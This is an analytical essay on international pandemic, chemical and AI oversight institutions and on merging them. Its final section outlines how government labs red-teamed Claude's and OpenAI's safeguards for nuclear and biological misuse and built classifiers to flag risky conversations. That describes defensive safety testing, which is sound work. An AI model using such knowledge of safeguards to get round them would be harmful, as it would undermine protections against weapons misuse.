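In 2020 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review how the world was handling COVID-19. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. In 2021 it recommended that the UN General Assembly create a council of heads of state and government from every region. Reviewers had proposed a similar council after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but governments never set it up.

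The council was supposed to keep leaders interested in pandemics between outbreaks. Members would review one another's preparations, help raise money and, in a crisis, deal with problems that health ministers could not solve. In Think Global Health (2023), panel members Clark, Johnson Sirleaf, Mauricio Cárdenas, Joanne Liu, Michel Kazatchkine and David Miliband explained why the council was needed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council met to coordinate policy, although finance, education and border officials were all making urgent decisions.

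The proposal was for much less than a merger. The six wrote that the council would have no legal authority over WHO and would not take over any of its work. In *Helen Clark*, a 2021 Devex interview, Clark said the council would monitor countries and hold them to account but was "not an operational body". If WHO resisted even this council, it would probably resist a merger that took away its outbreak staff.

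### WHO's counter-offer

In January 2023 Tedros published ten proposals for reforming how the world handles health emergencies. The first was a council of heads of state and other leaders, and the last was a stronger WHO at the centre of the system (Cullinan, 2023, *WHO Proposes High-Level Global Council to Guide Future Health Emergencies*).

| | The panel's council | The director-general's council |
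|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A UN General Assembly resolution | WHO's constitution |
| Relation to WHO | Independent | Works alongside WHO's own committees |
| Meetings | Between and during crises | During WHO's annual assembly |
| Main tasks | Keep leaders committed, review countries' preparations, help raise and oversee money | Remove obstacles to preparedness and response, encourage compliance with health rules, find gaps and raise money |

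The two councils had such similar tasks that they differed mainly in who would control them, which is the best evidence that WHO was resisting a rival to protect its own authority. Tedros agreed that presidents should be more involved, but wanted them to work within his organisation. He also had a reasonable argument on the merits. In his document, he blamed fragmented governance for slow and unfair responses to emergencies, and an outside council could have made this worse.

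Member states doubted Tedros's version too. *Tedros' 10-Point Proposal for Reforming Global Emergency Response Gets Mixed Review* (Fletcher, 2023) describes the discussion at WHO's 34-member Executive Board on 30 January 2023. China was wary of creating new institutions, and the United Kingdom agreed, asking whether another mechanism would make the system harder to navigate. Japan asked who would prepare the council's papers and how its meetings could fit into the assembly's crowded week. The United States warned WHO's staff not to "get ahead of member states", which were already negotiating on most of the same subjects.

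These governments were turning down a bigger role for WHO, so they were not defending its authority against other bodies. Their worry about duplication was probably sincere, since it would also apply to a council in New York. The American objection was partly about governments' power over WHO's staff, not WHO's power over a rival.

### The published case against the council

The main published objection appeared in Think Global Health in May 2023, a few weeks before the panel members' reply. It was that the council would almost certainly claim some of WHO's constitutional authority, so member states would have to revisit WHO's constitution. Much of the council's intended work was already under way elsewhere. Negotiators were discussing accountability in the pandemic treaty talks, and the World Bank had set up a Pandemic Fund to help pay for preparedness. Every new health body also has to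 coordinate with existing ones, which takes countries' time and money.

Its most interesting argument was that foreign ministries and security concerns drive the agenda at the UN in New York, whereas WHO's founders deliberately kept the organization "a step removed" from the General Assembly. Countries that disagree about almost everything else can still work together in WHO on vaccination or on eradicating a disease.

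The constitutional argument is fairly weak against a council with no legal powers. But presidents who met regularly to discuss pandemics would influence where funding went. The legal scholar Lawrence Gostin warns that new health institutions could undermine WHO's authority and that funders could take their money elsewhere. By September 2025, the Pandemic Fund had received $2.25 billion, more than half of WHO's budget for 2026–27. Donors might not have given that money to WHO otherwise, though.

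One way to separate self-interest from principle is to check whether the objectors' arguments also count against the alternative they preferred. The article supported a leaders' forum based on WHO's constitution. That forum would also need staff, meetings and coordination, so concern about duplication can't fully explain the preference. Concern about New York's politics can, because it is a reason to keep the leaders in Geneva. But the panel members answered that heads of government have no tradition of travelling to Geneva to report to WHO, so a forum there might lack the leaders who could make it useful.

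The panel also supported a stronger and better-funded WHO, so the agency's tasks and money would probably have been safe. But WHO would no longer have been the obvious place for leaders to discuss pandemics, and some of the opposition was probably about this loss of status.

### What was left by 2026

Diplomats left the council out of a draft declaration for the UN's first high-level meeting on pandemics, in September 2023, according to Devex's *UN pandemics declaration falls short of health leaders’ expectations*. Health Policy Watch's *Leaders Suggest UN May Be More Appropriate to Lead Pandemic Response* reported that Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, suggested at an event that week moving the treaty talks to New York if they remained "mired in confusion". Clark repeated her call for a council.

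The argument then moved to who would govern the treaty. In May 2024 a group of former leaders and health experts wrote in *Pandemic Agreement Governance* (Brundtland and Cárdenas) that a WHO committee could not do it. One signatory, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had led WHO from 1998 to 2003. A former director-general has much less reason to protect WHO's authority than a serving one, so her view is some evidence that the case for independent oversight had merit.

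Sirleaf and Clark, the panel's leaders, acknowledged in *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) that the council still didn't exist. They now asked for a "leaders group of political champions" to push for money and for governments to bring the treaty into force. The following May, Friends of the High-Level Meeting, a coalition that the panel had helped to convene, listed this group last among nine requests in *Increasing Ambition, Closing Gaps, and Delivering Change* (2026).

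The UN held its second high-level meeting on pandemics on 25 September 2026. Governments had planned to adopt a declaration by consensus, but the United States and a few others objected. Seventeen days later the General Assembly adopted it by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The declaration is not binding, and there is no sign that it created a council or a leaders' group. The coalition Friends of the High-Level Meeting mentioned neither in its response, *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026). The coalition complained that the declaration had few measurable commitments, but welcomed a plan to review progress in about two years.

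WHO clearly tried to house the proposed council itself, but there is much less evidence that this is why the proposal failed. Governments negotiated both declarations, and they had their own reasons to avoid a council that would judge their preparations. By 2026 the loudest complaints were that WHO had too much power. Italy thought WHO's recent agreements expanded the organization's role beyond its constitution and infringed on national sovereignty (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). The United States objected to references to the same agreements (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*).

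### Keeping health work a step away from security

The argument about politics is serious because disease control depends on trust. WHO can't enter a country without its consent, and it often learns about an outbreak from the government that has the most to lose by reporting it. Governments may report less if they think others could later use the information to justify sanctions or accuse them of making weapons.

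Pakistan is an example of what can happen when health work and security work mix. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign there while looking for Osama bin Laden. Militant leaders later banned polio vaccination in parts of the north-west, citing spying and American drone strikes, and gunmen killed vaccinators. The militants might have done this anyway, but the fake campaign made their suspicions much easier to believe.

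WHO tries to avoid the problem by dealing with the effects of a possible attack and leaving others to assign blame. Its main rules on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations of 2005, require states to share information about unusual health events "irrespective of origin or source". A government can therefore report a suspicious anthrax outbreak without saying whether it was an attack. WHO can lend experts to the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged weapons use, but it does not run them.

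WHO kept to a medical role in Syria. After a suspected chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, it reported that about 500 patients had symptoms consistent with exposure to toxic chemicals. It demanded access to treat people and assess the effects on their health, but it had no formal part in the forensic inquiry. The OPCW investigated and, in January 2023, blamed the Syrian air force. Throughout that time, WHO needed the Syrian government's cooperation to deliver medicine, and accusing the government could have put those deliveries at risk.

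The search for the origin of COVID-19 was harder to keep out of politics. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second round of studies that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused. Although WHO was investigating a possible accident rather than a weapon, the question had become part of the rivalry between China and the United States. A merged institution with weapons inspectors on its staff might get even less cooperation.

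WHO's caution also protects its own interests, since it avoids quarrels with the governments that fund it. But WHO would have the same reason to be cautious if its budget and tasks were secure, so its objection is mostly one of principle. The drawback of this caution is that other bodies lack trained biological inspectors.

Some people in global health want to reduce this distance. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence" and a core part of national security, according to *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Sirleaf and Clark also suggested exploring whether defence budgets could pay for health security. Neither idea requires a merger. For example, a defence ministry can pay for a disease laboratory without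 putting the laboratory's staff under the same director as weapons inspectors.

International law also limits what WHO can do. In 1993 its members asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be legal, given their effects on health. The court declined to answer in 1996. It said that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons but not with their legality, because UN agencies have only the powers that states give them. Merging WHO with the IAEA would not remove that limit unless states also agreed on new powers.

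### The 1959 agreement with the IAEA

WHO already has a formal agreement with a nuclear body. Its members approved the agreement, with the IAEA, in May 1959. In it, WHO recognises that the IAEA has the main responsibility for encouraging and coordinating research on peaceful atomic energy, but keeps its own right to work on all aspects of international health, including research.

The controversial clause requires either organisation to consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement" when it plans a programme on a subject in which the other has, or may have, a substantial interest. Another article allows both to limit how they share confidential information.

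Critics say that the clause gives the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy, a veto over WHO's research on radiation. From 2007 to 2017, campaigners from IndependentWHO stood outside WHO's headquarters in Geneva to demand that it revise the agreement. They accused WHO of understating the harm from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and said that the IAEA had kept it from publishing the proceedings of a 1995 conference on the subject. Hiroshi Nakajima, who led WHO at the time, later told a documentary maker that the IAEA had the authority in nuclear matters.

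WHO denies that it is subordinate to the IAEA. It says that the agreement does not affect its independence and that UN organisations often have similar arrangements with one another. The wording mostly supports WHO. The duty to consult applies equally to both organisations, and "with a view to" describes an aim, so WHO could consult the IAEA, fail to agree and go ahead anyway. But the clause doesn't specify what happens after a disagreement, and a cautious official might drop a project rather than risk one.

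WHO's later work is also evidence against a veto. In 2005 a group of UN organisations including WHO and the IAEA announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from Chernobyl's radiation. WHO's full report the next year added people in less contaminated areas and put the figure at up to about 9,000. In 2013 WHO estimated that some people near the damaged Fukushima plant had a slightly higher risk of cancer, and Japanese officials complained that it had exaggerated the risk. WHO also published studies in the 1980s on the health effects of nuclear war, and in 2025 its members voted to have it update them.

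The IAEA could still have influenced WHO in less visible ways. Critics would have a much stronger case if they could point to a study that WHO planned, discussed with the IAEA and then abandoned against the advice of its own scientists, but no public document seems to show this. A lack of money and radiation specialists could also explain why WHO did less research than the critics wanted.

The long dispute suggests that a merger would create distrust even if nobody interfered with the research. WHO and the IAEA have separate leaders, budgets and meetings of member states, yet campaigners still suspected that one controlled the other. In a merged institution, one director would have the power to stop a study of radiation to protect nuclear energy, or a study of AI's dangers to protect a programme promoting its use. Keeping promotion out of the institution would be a better safeguard than a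 promise of independence.

### Five years of talks on a pandemic treaty

While the council faded, WHO's members were negotiating the treaty that some of its opponents preferred.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | WHO's members agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty |
| May 2024 | They miss their first deadline but amend the International Health Regulations |
| May 2025 | They adopt the Pandemic Agreement without its annex on pathogens |
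| July 2025 | Talks on the annex begin |
| September 2025 | The amended regulations take effect |
| May 2026 | Members miss the deadline for the annex |
| May 2027 | New deadline for the annex |

WHO says the agreement is designed to be legally binding, but no country can sign it until the annex is ready. Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. Even if negotiators meet the new deadline, almost five and a half years will have passed since governments decided to start.

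Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation. The dispute is over how firmly to tie the sharing of pathogens to the sharing of benefits. African countries want pathogen data to stay in national or regional hands until a manufacturer signs a contract to share benefits, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Others reply that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. Germany and the European Union insist that companies should transfer technology only voluntarily.

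WHO wants its members to finish, so competition over authority has little to do with this delay. Tedros told negotiators in November 2026 that they did not need "a perfect system for all time". The consensus rule does not fully explain the delay either, since WHO's members passed the Pandemic Agreement by a committee vote in May 2025, with 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. Members could outvote the countries where most vaccine makers are based, but that would not produce many vaccines to share.

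Moving the talks to New York, as Santos suggested, would probably not have solved this. The same disputes over technology and patents came up in the General Assembly in 2026. Diplomats there produced a declaration faster than those in Geneva produced a treaty, but mainly because the declaration imposes no obligations.

### Does a weaker agency resist or bargain?

The United States supplied about 18% of WHO's money before it withdrew. Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States left about $260 million in dues unpaid. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The other members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%, which covered only part of the loss.

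A poorer agency could become more defensive, because each task it loses gives governments one less reason to fund it. It could also become more willing to bargain, because it can no longer afford to do everything alone. The IAEA did some of both after its failure in Iraq, when it opposed a rival inspectorate but also strengthened its own inspectors' powers.

So far, WHO seems to be bargaining. According to Global Policy Forum's *The battle for global health supremacy*, WHO's members began a joint process in May 2026 to reform the global health system, based on a proposal that Tedros submitted at the Executive Board's request. One aim is to divide responsibilities better among organisations, so WHO could give up some tasks. But writing the proposal gave Tedros some control over the outcome. Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (2026) argued that coalitions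 of middle powers should drive the reform instead of leaving it to WHO's staff.

WHO may also gain work as smaller bodies close. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to check whether the world was ready for a pandemic, has issued its final report. The July 2026 draft of the UN declaration recognised a need for WHO to streamline monitoring. The coalition Friends of the High-Level Meeting also wanted governments to find a replacement for the board (*As Ebola Deaths Rise, the UN Pandemic Declaration Must Deliver Measurable Commitments*, 2026). An agency under financial pressure might welcome the extra responsibility, even if that meant reviewing some of its own work.

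This is too little evidence to say that weakness made WHO more cooperative. WHO faced its clearest rival in 2023, before the cuts, and by 2026 the panel was asking only for a leaders' group. The reform process will be a better test if members ask WHO to give up a task that brings in money. Governments planning a merger could reduce WHO's fears by guaranteeing its health budget, but this would not persuade a country with a suspicious outbreak to admit health staff from the same institution as weapons inspectors.

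The American withdrawal from WHO also makes the choice of forum more important. The United States no longer has a vote there, but it still has one in the General Assembly and a veto in the Security Council. A merged institution under the UN could bring the United States back into decisions about pandemics, along with its money and laboratories. It would also give the United States a new chance to obstruct agreements that WHO's remaining members can now reach without it.

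## Three chemical treaties with one secretariat

Three treaties on dangerous chemicals and waste have shared an executive secretary since 2011 and most of their staff since 2012. They are probably the best example of a partial merger that lasted, because each treaty still has its own members, legal text and decisions.

| Treaty | What it does | Members in 2025 | If members can't agree to add something to its lists |
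|---|---|---|---|
| Basel (1989) | Controls shipments of hazardous waste between countries | 191 | A three-quarters majority can decide |
| Rotterdam (1998) | Lets countries refuse imports of listed chemicals | 167 | One objection blocks the addition |
| Stockholm (2001) | Bans or restricts pollutants that persist in the environment | 186 | A three-quarters majority can decide |

The subjects of the three treaties overlap a great deal. For example, the same pesticide can fall under Stockholm's rules on production, Rotterdam's on trade and Basel's on the disposal of old stocks.

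### Ten years of small steps

In February 2002 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) encouraged the secretariats of overlapping environmental treaties to work together more. By 2005 all three chemical treaties had offices in Geneva, although the Rotterdam staff who dealt with pesticides worked at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in Rome. In 2006 Switzerland proposed a joint head for the three secretariats, with support from Norway and Senegal. According to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, the other members did not accept the proposal. They agreed to set up a working group instead.

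The group had fifteen representatives from each treaty and met three times in 2007 and 2008. Each treaty's members then adopted the group's recommendations separately, in almost identical decisions. In February 2010 the members of all three treaties met at the same time in Bali. They agreed on joint legal, computing and financial services, joint audits, a common budget cycle and a joint head for a trial period of two years.

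Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process*, argue that biodiversity treaties should use the same model. They think members accepted the changes largely because the reorganisation was not allowed to raise costs and was regularly reviewed. Members had also decided that any savings should go towards helping countries carry out the treaties. Switzerland and other donors paid for the studies and extra meetings.

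Jim Willis, who had run chemicals control at the US Environmental Protection Agency, became joint executive secretary in April 2011. He replaced the separate secretariats with four branches that each served all three treaties. The branches handled administration, the running of the conventions, technical assistance and science. Only five countries and the European Union commented on his plan, and he put it into effect in February 2012, ten months before the deadline.

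The three conferences negotiate their budgets together, but each adopts its own. Each treaty also has its own trust fund, which works much like a ring-fenced budget. For 2018 and 2019, the budgets came to $29.5 million from the trust funds and $15.5 million in voluntary contributions.

The merger did not include the Rome office. Willis's mandate covered only UNEP's staff, and the Rome staff had no real part in preparing the plan. In 2017 the Rotterdam treaty still had a second executive secretary at the FAO. There is no sign that the FAO resisted a fuller merger, but combining offices was evidently much easier inside one parent organisation than across two. A merger of AI, nuclear and biological oversight would have to combine offices across several organisations, since the IAEA, WHO and the UN disarmament office answer to different governing bodies.

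### Small savings and slow services

The evaluation offices of UNEP and the FAO commissioned the first full review, *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the “Synergies Decisions”* (Risby and Amador, 2013). Risby and Amador interviewed officials, sent member states a questionnaire and visited Brazil, the Czech Republic and Uruguay. They finished collecting evidence in August 2012, when the new structure was six months old, so they could judge the reorganisation much better than its results.

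The secretariat estimated that it would save between $2.3 million and $2.6 million in 2012 and 2013, equal to about 8% of the core budget for 2018 and 2019. It cut two director posts, gave up some office space and reduced travel. But more than half of the estimated savings came from holding the 2013 conferences back to back, which members could have done with three separate secretariats. Risby and Amador could not check the total because the secretariat gave them no baseline, although Mexico had asked for a comparison of the old and new costs. Some members pointed out that the new structure needed four extra senior posts, one to head each branch.

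The merger improved the secretariat's structure more than its services to member states. One official could now attend a workshop that had previously needed three. But the reorganisation took up so much staff time that many joint activities were postponed to the next work programme. A shared system for exchanging information on chemicals, in preparation since 2009, still did not work. Joint computing services were also delayed by about two years, partly because staff disagreed about whether to contract the work out. Risby and Amador found no substantive evidence that the merger had reduced anyone's exposure to dangerous chemicals, and most of their interviewees thought it was too early to expect any.

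Moore Stephens, a British consultancy, carried out a second review four years later. It interviewed 100 people and received about 150 survey responses, according to BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*, and made 40 recommendations. Boljkovac and colleagues write that the review found clear benefits for the organisation, mostly "incremental and managerial". Members had asked for particular attention to cost savings and to money freed for developing countries, but a couple of delegates found the review "rather light" on these points, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24 April* (2017). Five years after the merger, its financial benefit was still hard to determine.

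There is little sign that work on one treaty has crowded out work on another, even though they share staff. Basel's members extended their controls to more plastic waste in 2019 and to all electronic waste in 2022, and Stockholm's members have added 19 pollutants or groups of pollutants since 2009. The Rome office came closest to being neglected, and that was because the merger left it out.

More than 1,600 people attended the joint conferences in 2017, and the members took over 60 decisions in two weeks. Meeting jointly saves small delegations two trips, but a dispute at the end can affect all three treaties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes such a dispute in May 2025. Two countries blocked the Central and Eastern European group's nominations for the treaties' committees, and Russia objected when the group said it had settled the matter by a vote.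 Too few members were present to overturn the chair's ruling against the nominations, so the region filled none of its open seats under any of the three treaties. Separate conferences would have given the group more time to resolve the dispute, though they might only have repeated it three times, since the group is much the same in each.

### Twenty years of deadlock over asbestos

A shared secretariat has not helped the Rotterdam treaty with its worst problem, the need for consensus to list a chemical. Listing requires countries to share information about a chemical and lets each importing country decide whether to accept it, rather than banning it. The treaty's scientific committee has long recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, a carcinogen that some countries still use in roofing and pipes, but a few governments have always refused.

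The objectors change over time. Insurance Journal (2011) reported a UN spokesman's possibly incomplete list of countries that had opposed the listing that year. *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, identifies the six that objected in 2023.

| Conference | Countries that opposed listing chrysotile |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
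| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

Only Kyrgyzstan appears all three times. Canada, once a major exporter, dropped its opposition and later banned asbestos at home, but this made no difference because other countries still objected.

Supporters of listing have tried twice to avoid the veto. In 2017 some members proposed letting a three-quarters majority add chemicals, as the Basel and Stockholm treaties do. Cameroon's delegate complained that the rules let a few interests destroy an idea that most members supported. According to Hazards, a magazine close to the trade unions, governments friendly to the asbestos industry vetoed the change. In 2023 other members proposed a new list for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. The list would bind only the countries that ratified it. The proposal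 needed a three-quarters majority and narrowly failed.

The latest attempt to list chrysotile failed in May 2025, when some of the main producing countries again refused. By then, chrysotile had been on the agenda for 20 years (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Members will return to it at their next conference, tentatively planned for April 2027 in Panama City.

Two decisions on the pesticide chlorpyrifos in the same fortnight of 2025 came close to being an experiment on the consensus rule. Stockholm's members agreed to eliminate it, with a long list of temporary exemptions, while Rotterdam's members could not agree even to list it, a much milder step. The treaties shared a secretariat, and mostly the same governments were meeting in the same building. The results likely differed in part because Stockholm's members can vote, as they did in 2015 to list another pesticide, which gives a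 lone objector more reason to compromise. But the exemptions also made the ban easier to accept, and countries can opt out of new Stockholm listings. The comparison therefore supports voting as a remedy but does not show that it would be enough by itself.

Joint conferences may also help a dispute spread from one treaty to another. In 2017, members of the Rotterdam and Stockholm treaties had nearly finished plans for committees to deal with countries that broke the rules. A small group of countries insisted on tying these plans to money for developing countries, and neither plan was approved that year. This was issue linkage, but it linked subjects within each treaty and might have happened at separate conferences too. The dispute only delayed the plans, which Rotterdam's members approved in 2019 and Stockholm's in 2023.

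### Why chemicals were easier to combine

The chemical treaties had advantages that AI, nuclear and biological oversight would lack. They deal with many of the same substances, and a country's environment ministry is often responsible for all three. The secretariats were already in one city and their heads held the same rank, so none was obviously taking over the others. The BWC's tiny support unit, by contrast, could hardly join the IAEA on equal terms.

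The chemical treaties also involve few military secrets. Governments and companies keep some commercial information confidential, but a country can discuss the dangers of a pesticide without revealing anything about its defences. None of the three treaties has inspectors who can demand entry to a factory. A country that loses an argument about asbestos loses some trade, but its government might see losing one about access to a nuclear site or a pathogen laboratory as a risk to national security.

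Even with these advantages, the arrangement has been slow to grow. In 2017 Switzerland and the African countries wanted to prepare for adding the secretariat of the Minamata Convention, a new treaty on mercury. China, Jamaica and the United States urged caution because the treaty's members had not yet met to decide. Nine years later, Boljkovac and colleagues still listed it as a future candidate. A nuclear inspectorate seems unlikely to join a body for AI and biology quickly if a treaty on one toxic metal has not joined this arrangement in nine years.

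The model could still work for the least sensitive tasks. The BWC's unit and a new AI body could share lawyers, computer systems and conference staff while keeping separate rules and trust funds. That would save some money, though perhaps not much, and would not require states to reopen the biological treaty. But it would do little about AI systems that help people make pathogens unless the two staffs also worked together on the subject itself, and the chemical secretariats found that kind of cooperation harder than sharing offices.

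### UN80 and the attempt to close UNAIDS

The UN is now trying to combine organisations much faster, mainly because it is short of money. Secretary-General António Guterres launched a reform programme called UN80 in 2025. That September he proposed studying several mergers, including one between the UN's population fund and UN Women, its agency for women's rights. He also proposed closing UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV, by the end of 2026 and moving its expertise into other UN bodies.

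UNAIDS was already a joint programme, with ten UN agencies and the World Bank as co-sponsors. On 26 October 2026 its board unanimously rejected the closure, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It chose instead to turn UNAIDS into a smaller "hub" that would lead advocacy, coordinate the other agencies, track progress and support communities affected by HIV. The co-sponsors would take over more of the technical work. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that UNAIDS had already cut its staff from 608 to 294 for lack of money, before any merger could take place.

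Some of the opposition may have been self-interested, since closure would have ended the remaining staff's jobs. Executive director Winnie Byanyima welcomed the board's decision and thanked the countries, donors and activists who had "stood firm", though her own term was due to end in December either way. The governments that fund or rely on UNAIDS had different reasons to object. About two-thirds of the remaining staff work in sub-Saharan Africa, and in November UNAIDS (2026) publicised a warning from southern African health ministers that disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS by 2030. Those ministers were objecting on the merits, because they worried about losing help with a disease.

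By late 2026 the board had decided to keep UNAIDS but had not decided exactly what form it would take. A team of staff, co-sponsors and community representatives still had to write a costed plan, and Guterres had to appoint an interim head to manage the change.

Members of the chemical treaties spent ten years on their merger, tested it before making it permanent and kept the savings for their own work. Guterres gave UNAIDS about fifteen months, with the aim of cutting the UN's costs. Governments that rely on the IAEA or WHO would probably be just as suspicious of a merger that began as a way to save money.

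## AI institutes that test for biological and nuclear risks

Two government institutes that test AI models, one in London and one in Washington, started with the kind of technical cooperation that the chemical secretariats found difficult. They bring together people who understand AI, computer security and biology, though neither institute has a treaty or law of its own. They are probably the closest working example of joint oversight of AI and biological dangers, but they can only test and advise.

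### Who tests for what

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in its science and technology department in November 2023. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million of public money. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and, as the journalist Quinn reported, told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyber-attacks and the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100, including weapons inspectors and public health researchers. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy and operations. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

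The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the department has since renamed it again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI exists by the secretary's decision, so a later secretary could close it. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to write the center into law and thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

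CAISI has much less than that. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says that Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026. NIST puts the figure at $11 million and planned to raise it to $28 million in 2027, while IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. NIST's $11 million figure is about five times what the BWC's support unit receives.

CAISI leads unclassified tests of AI models for dangers such as hacking, biological misuse and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, leads the nuclear and radiological tests instead. The department also coordinates the government's assessments of chemical and biological threats, according to its *AI*. The United States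 therefore added AI testing to an existing nuclear agency instead of moving nuclear experts into the AI institute.

### One nuclear test from request to use

In April 2024, NNSA began working with the AI company Anthropic to find out whether its model, Claude, could help someone make a nuclear weapon. A private company could not easily judge this alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. An NNSA official told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)).

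According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude for weaknesses in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

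NNSA could not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations. To test the classifier, Anthropic's staff therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples and ran them through it. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were right. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8% divided by 5.2%). Real conversations are almost all harmless, so even a false alarm rate too low to show up in a few hundred prompts could produce many false alarms. After Anthropic began using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news during a crisis in the Middle East. A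 second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic chose to use the classifier and decided how much traffic to monitor and what to do about the results. NNSA supplied the knowledge but did not decide whether Claude was safe enough to sell.

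### A biological test inside one team

In May 2025, a team at Britain's AISI that knew about both AI and biology began testing the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop people from misusing its models in biology. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of the safeguards and information that an attacker would not have. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two groups met about once a week until August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI chose how to respond, sometimes changing the product and sometimes retraining its filters, and AISI then tested again. AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger at the end.

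| Step | Nuclear test of Claude | Biological test of OpenAI's models | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the danger | NNSA | AISI's biosecurity specialists | Experts in the danger, in any institution |
| Opening the model to testers | Anthropic | OpenAI | An agreement with the company |
| Looking for weaknesses | NNSA staff | AISI staff with AI and biosecurity skills | A joint team, or close cooperation |
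| Building the safeguard | Anthropic, from NNSA's list | OpenAI, after AISI's reports | An agreement to share findings |
| Checking it | NNSA | AISI | An agreement to test again |
| Deciding on its use | Anthropic | OpenAI | A law, if governments are to decide |

Only the search for a model's weaknesses clearly benefits from putting AI and biology experts in one place, because a biologist who spots a dangerous answer can immediately ask a colleague how to get the model to repeat it. The other steps worked under agreements between separate organisations. The British work moved faster than the nuclear work, but the comparison is unfair to NNSA because its staff were working with secrets, which a merged agency would still have to keep from most of its AI staff.

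This would be a much bigger obstacle for an international institution. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and none of them would want to share weapons knowledge with a staff drawn from many countries. Testing AI models for nuclear risks would probably have to stay in national laboratories, which could tell the institution whether a model had passed. Tests for biological risks would be easier to share, although they also involve information that should stay private.

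An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would extend this kind of cooperation. NIST, the nuclear laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each level, modelled on how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would share a common scale, but each would keep its own experts.

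### Hacking on the agenda

Hacking is the subject most likely to be crowding out biology at these institutes. Of the roughly forty blog posts AISI published between January and late October 2026, ten have "cyber" in the title and two, both from 26 October, are filed under chemistry and biology (AISI). But the institute may be more willing to publish results on hacking than on biology, where details could help an attacker. It was also recruiting a virologist that summer, according to AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*. Without figures for each team's staff over time, there is no way to tell whether biology has lost resources.

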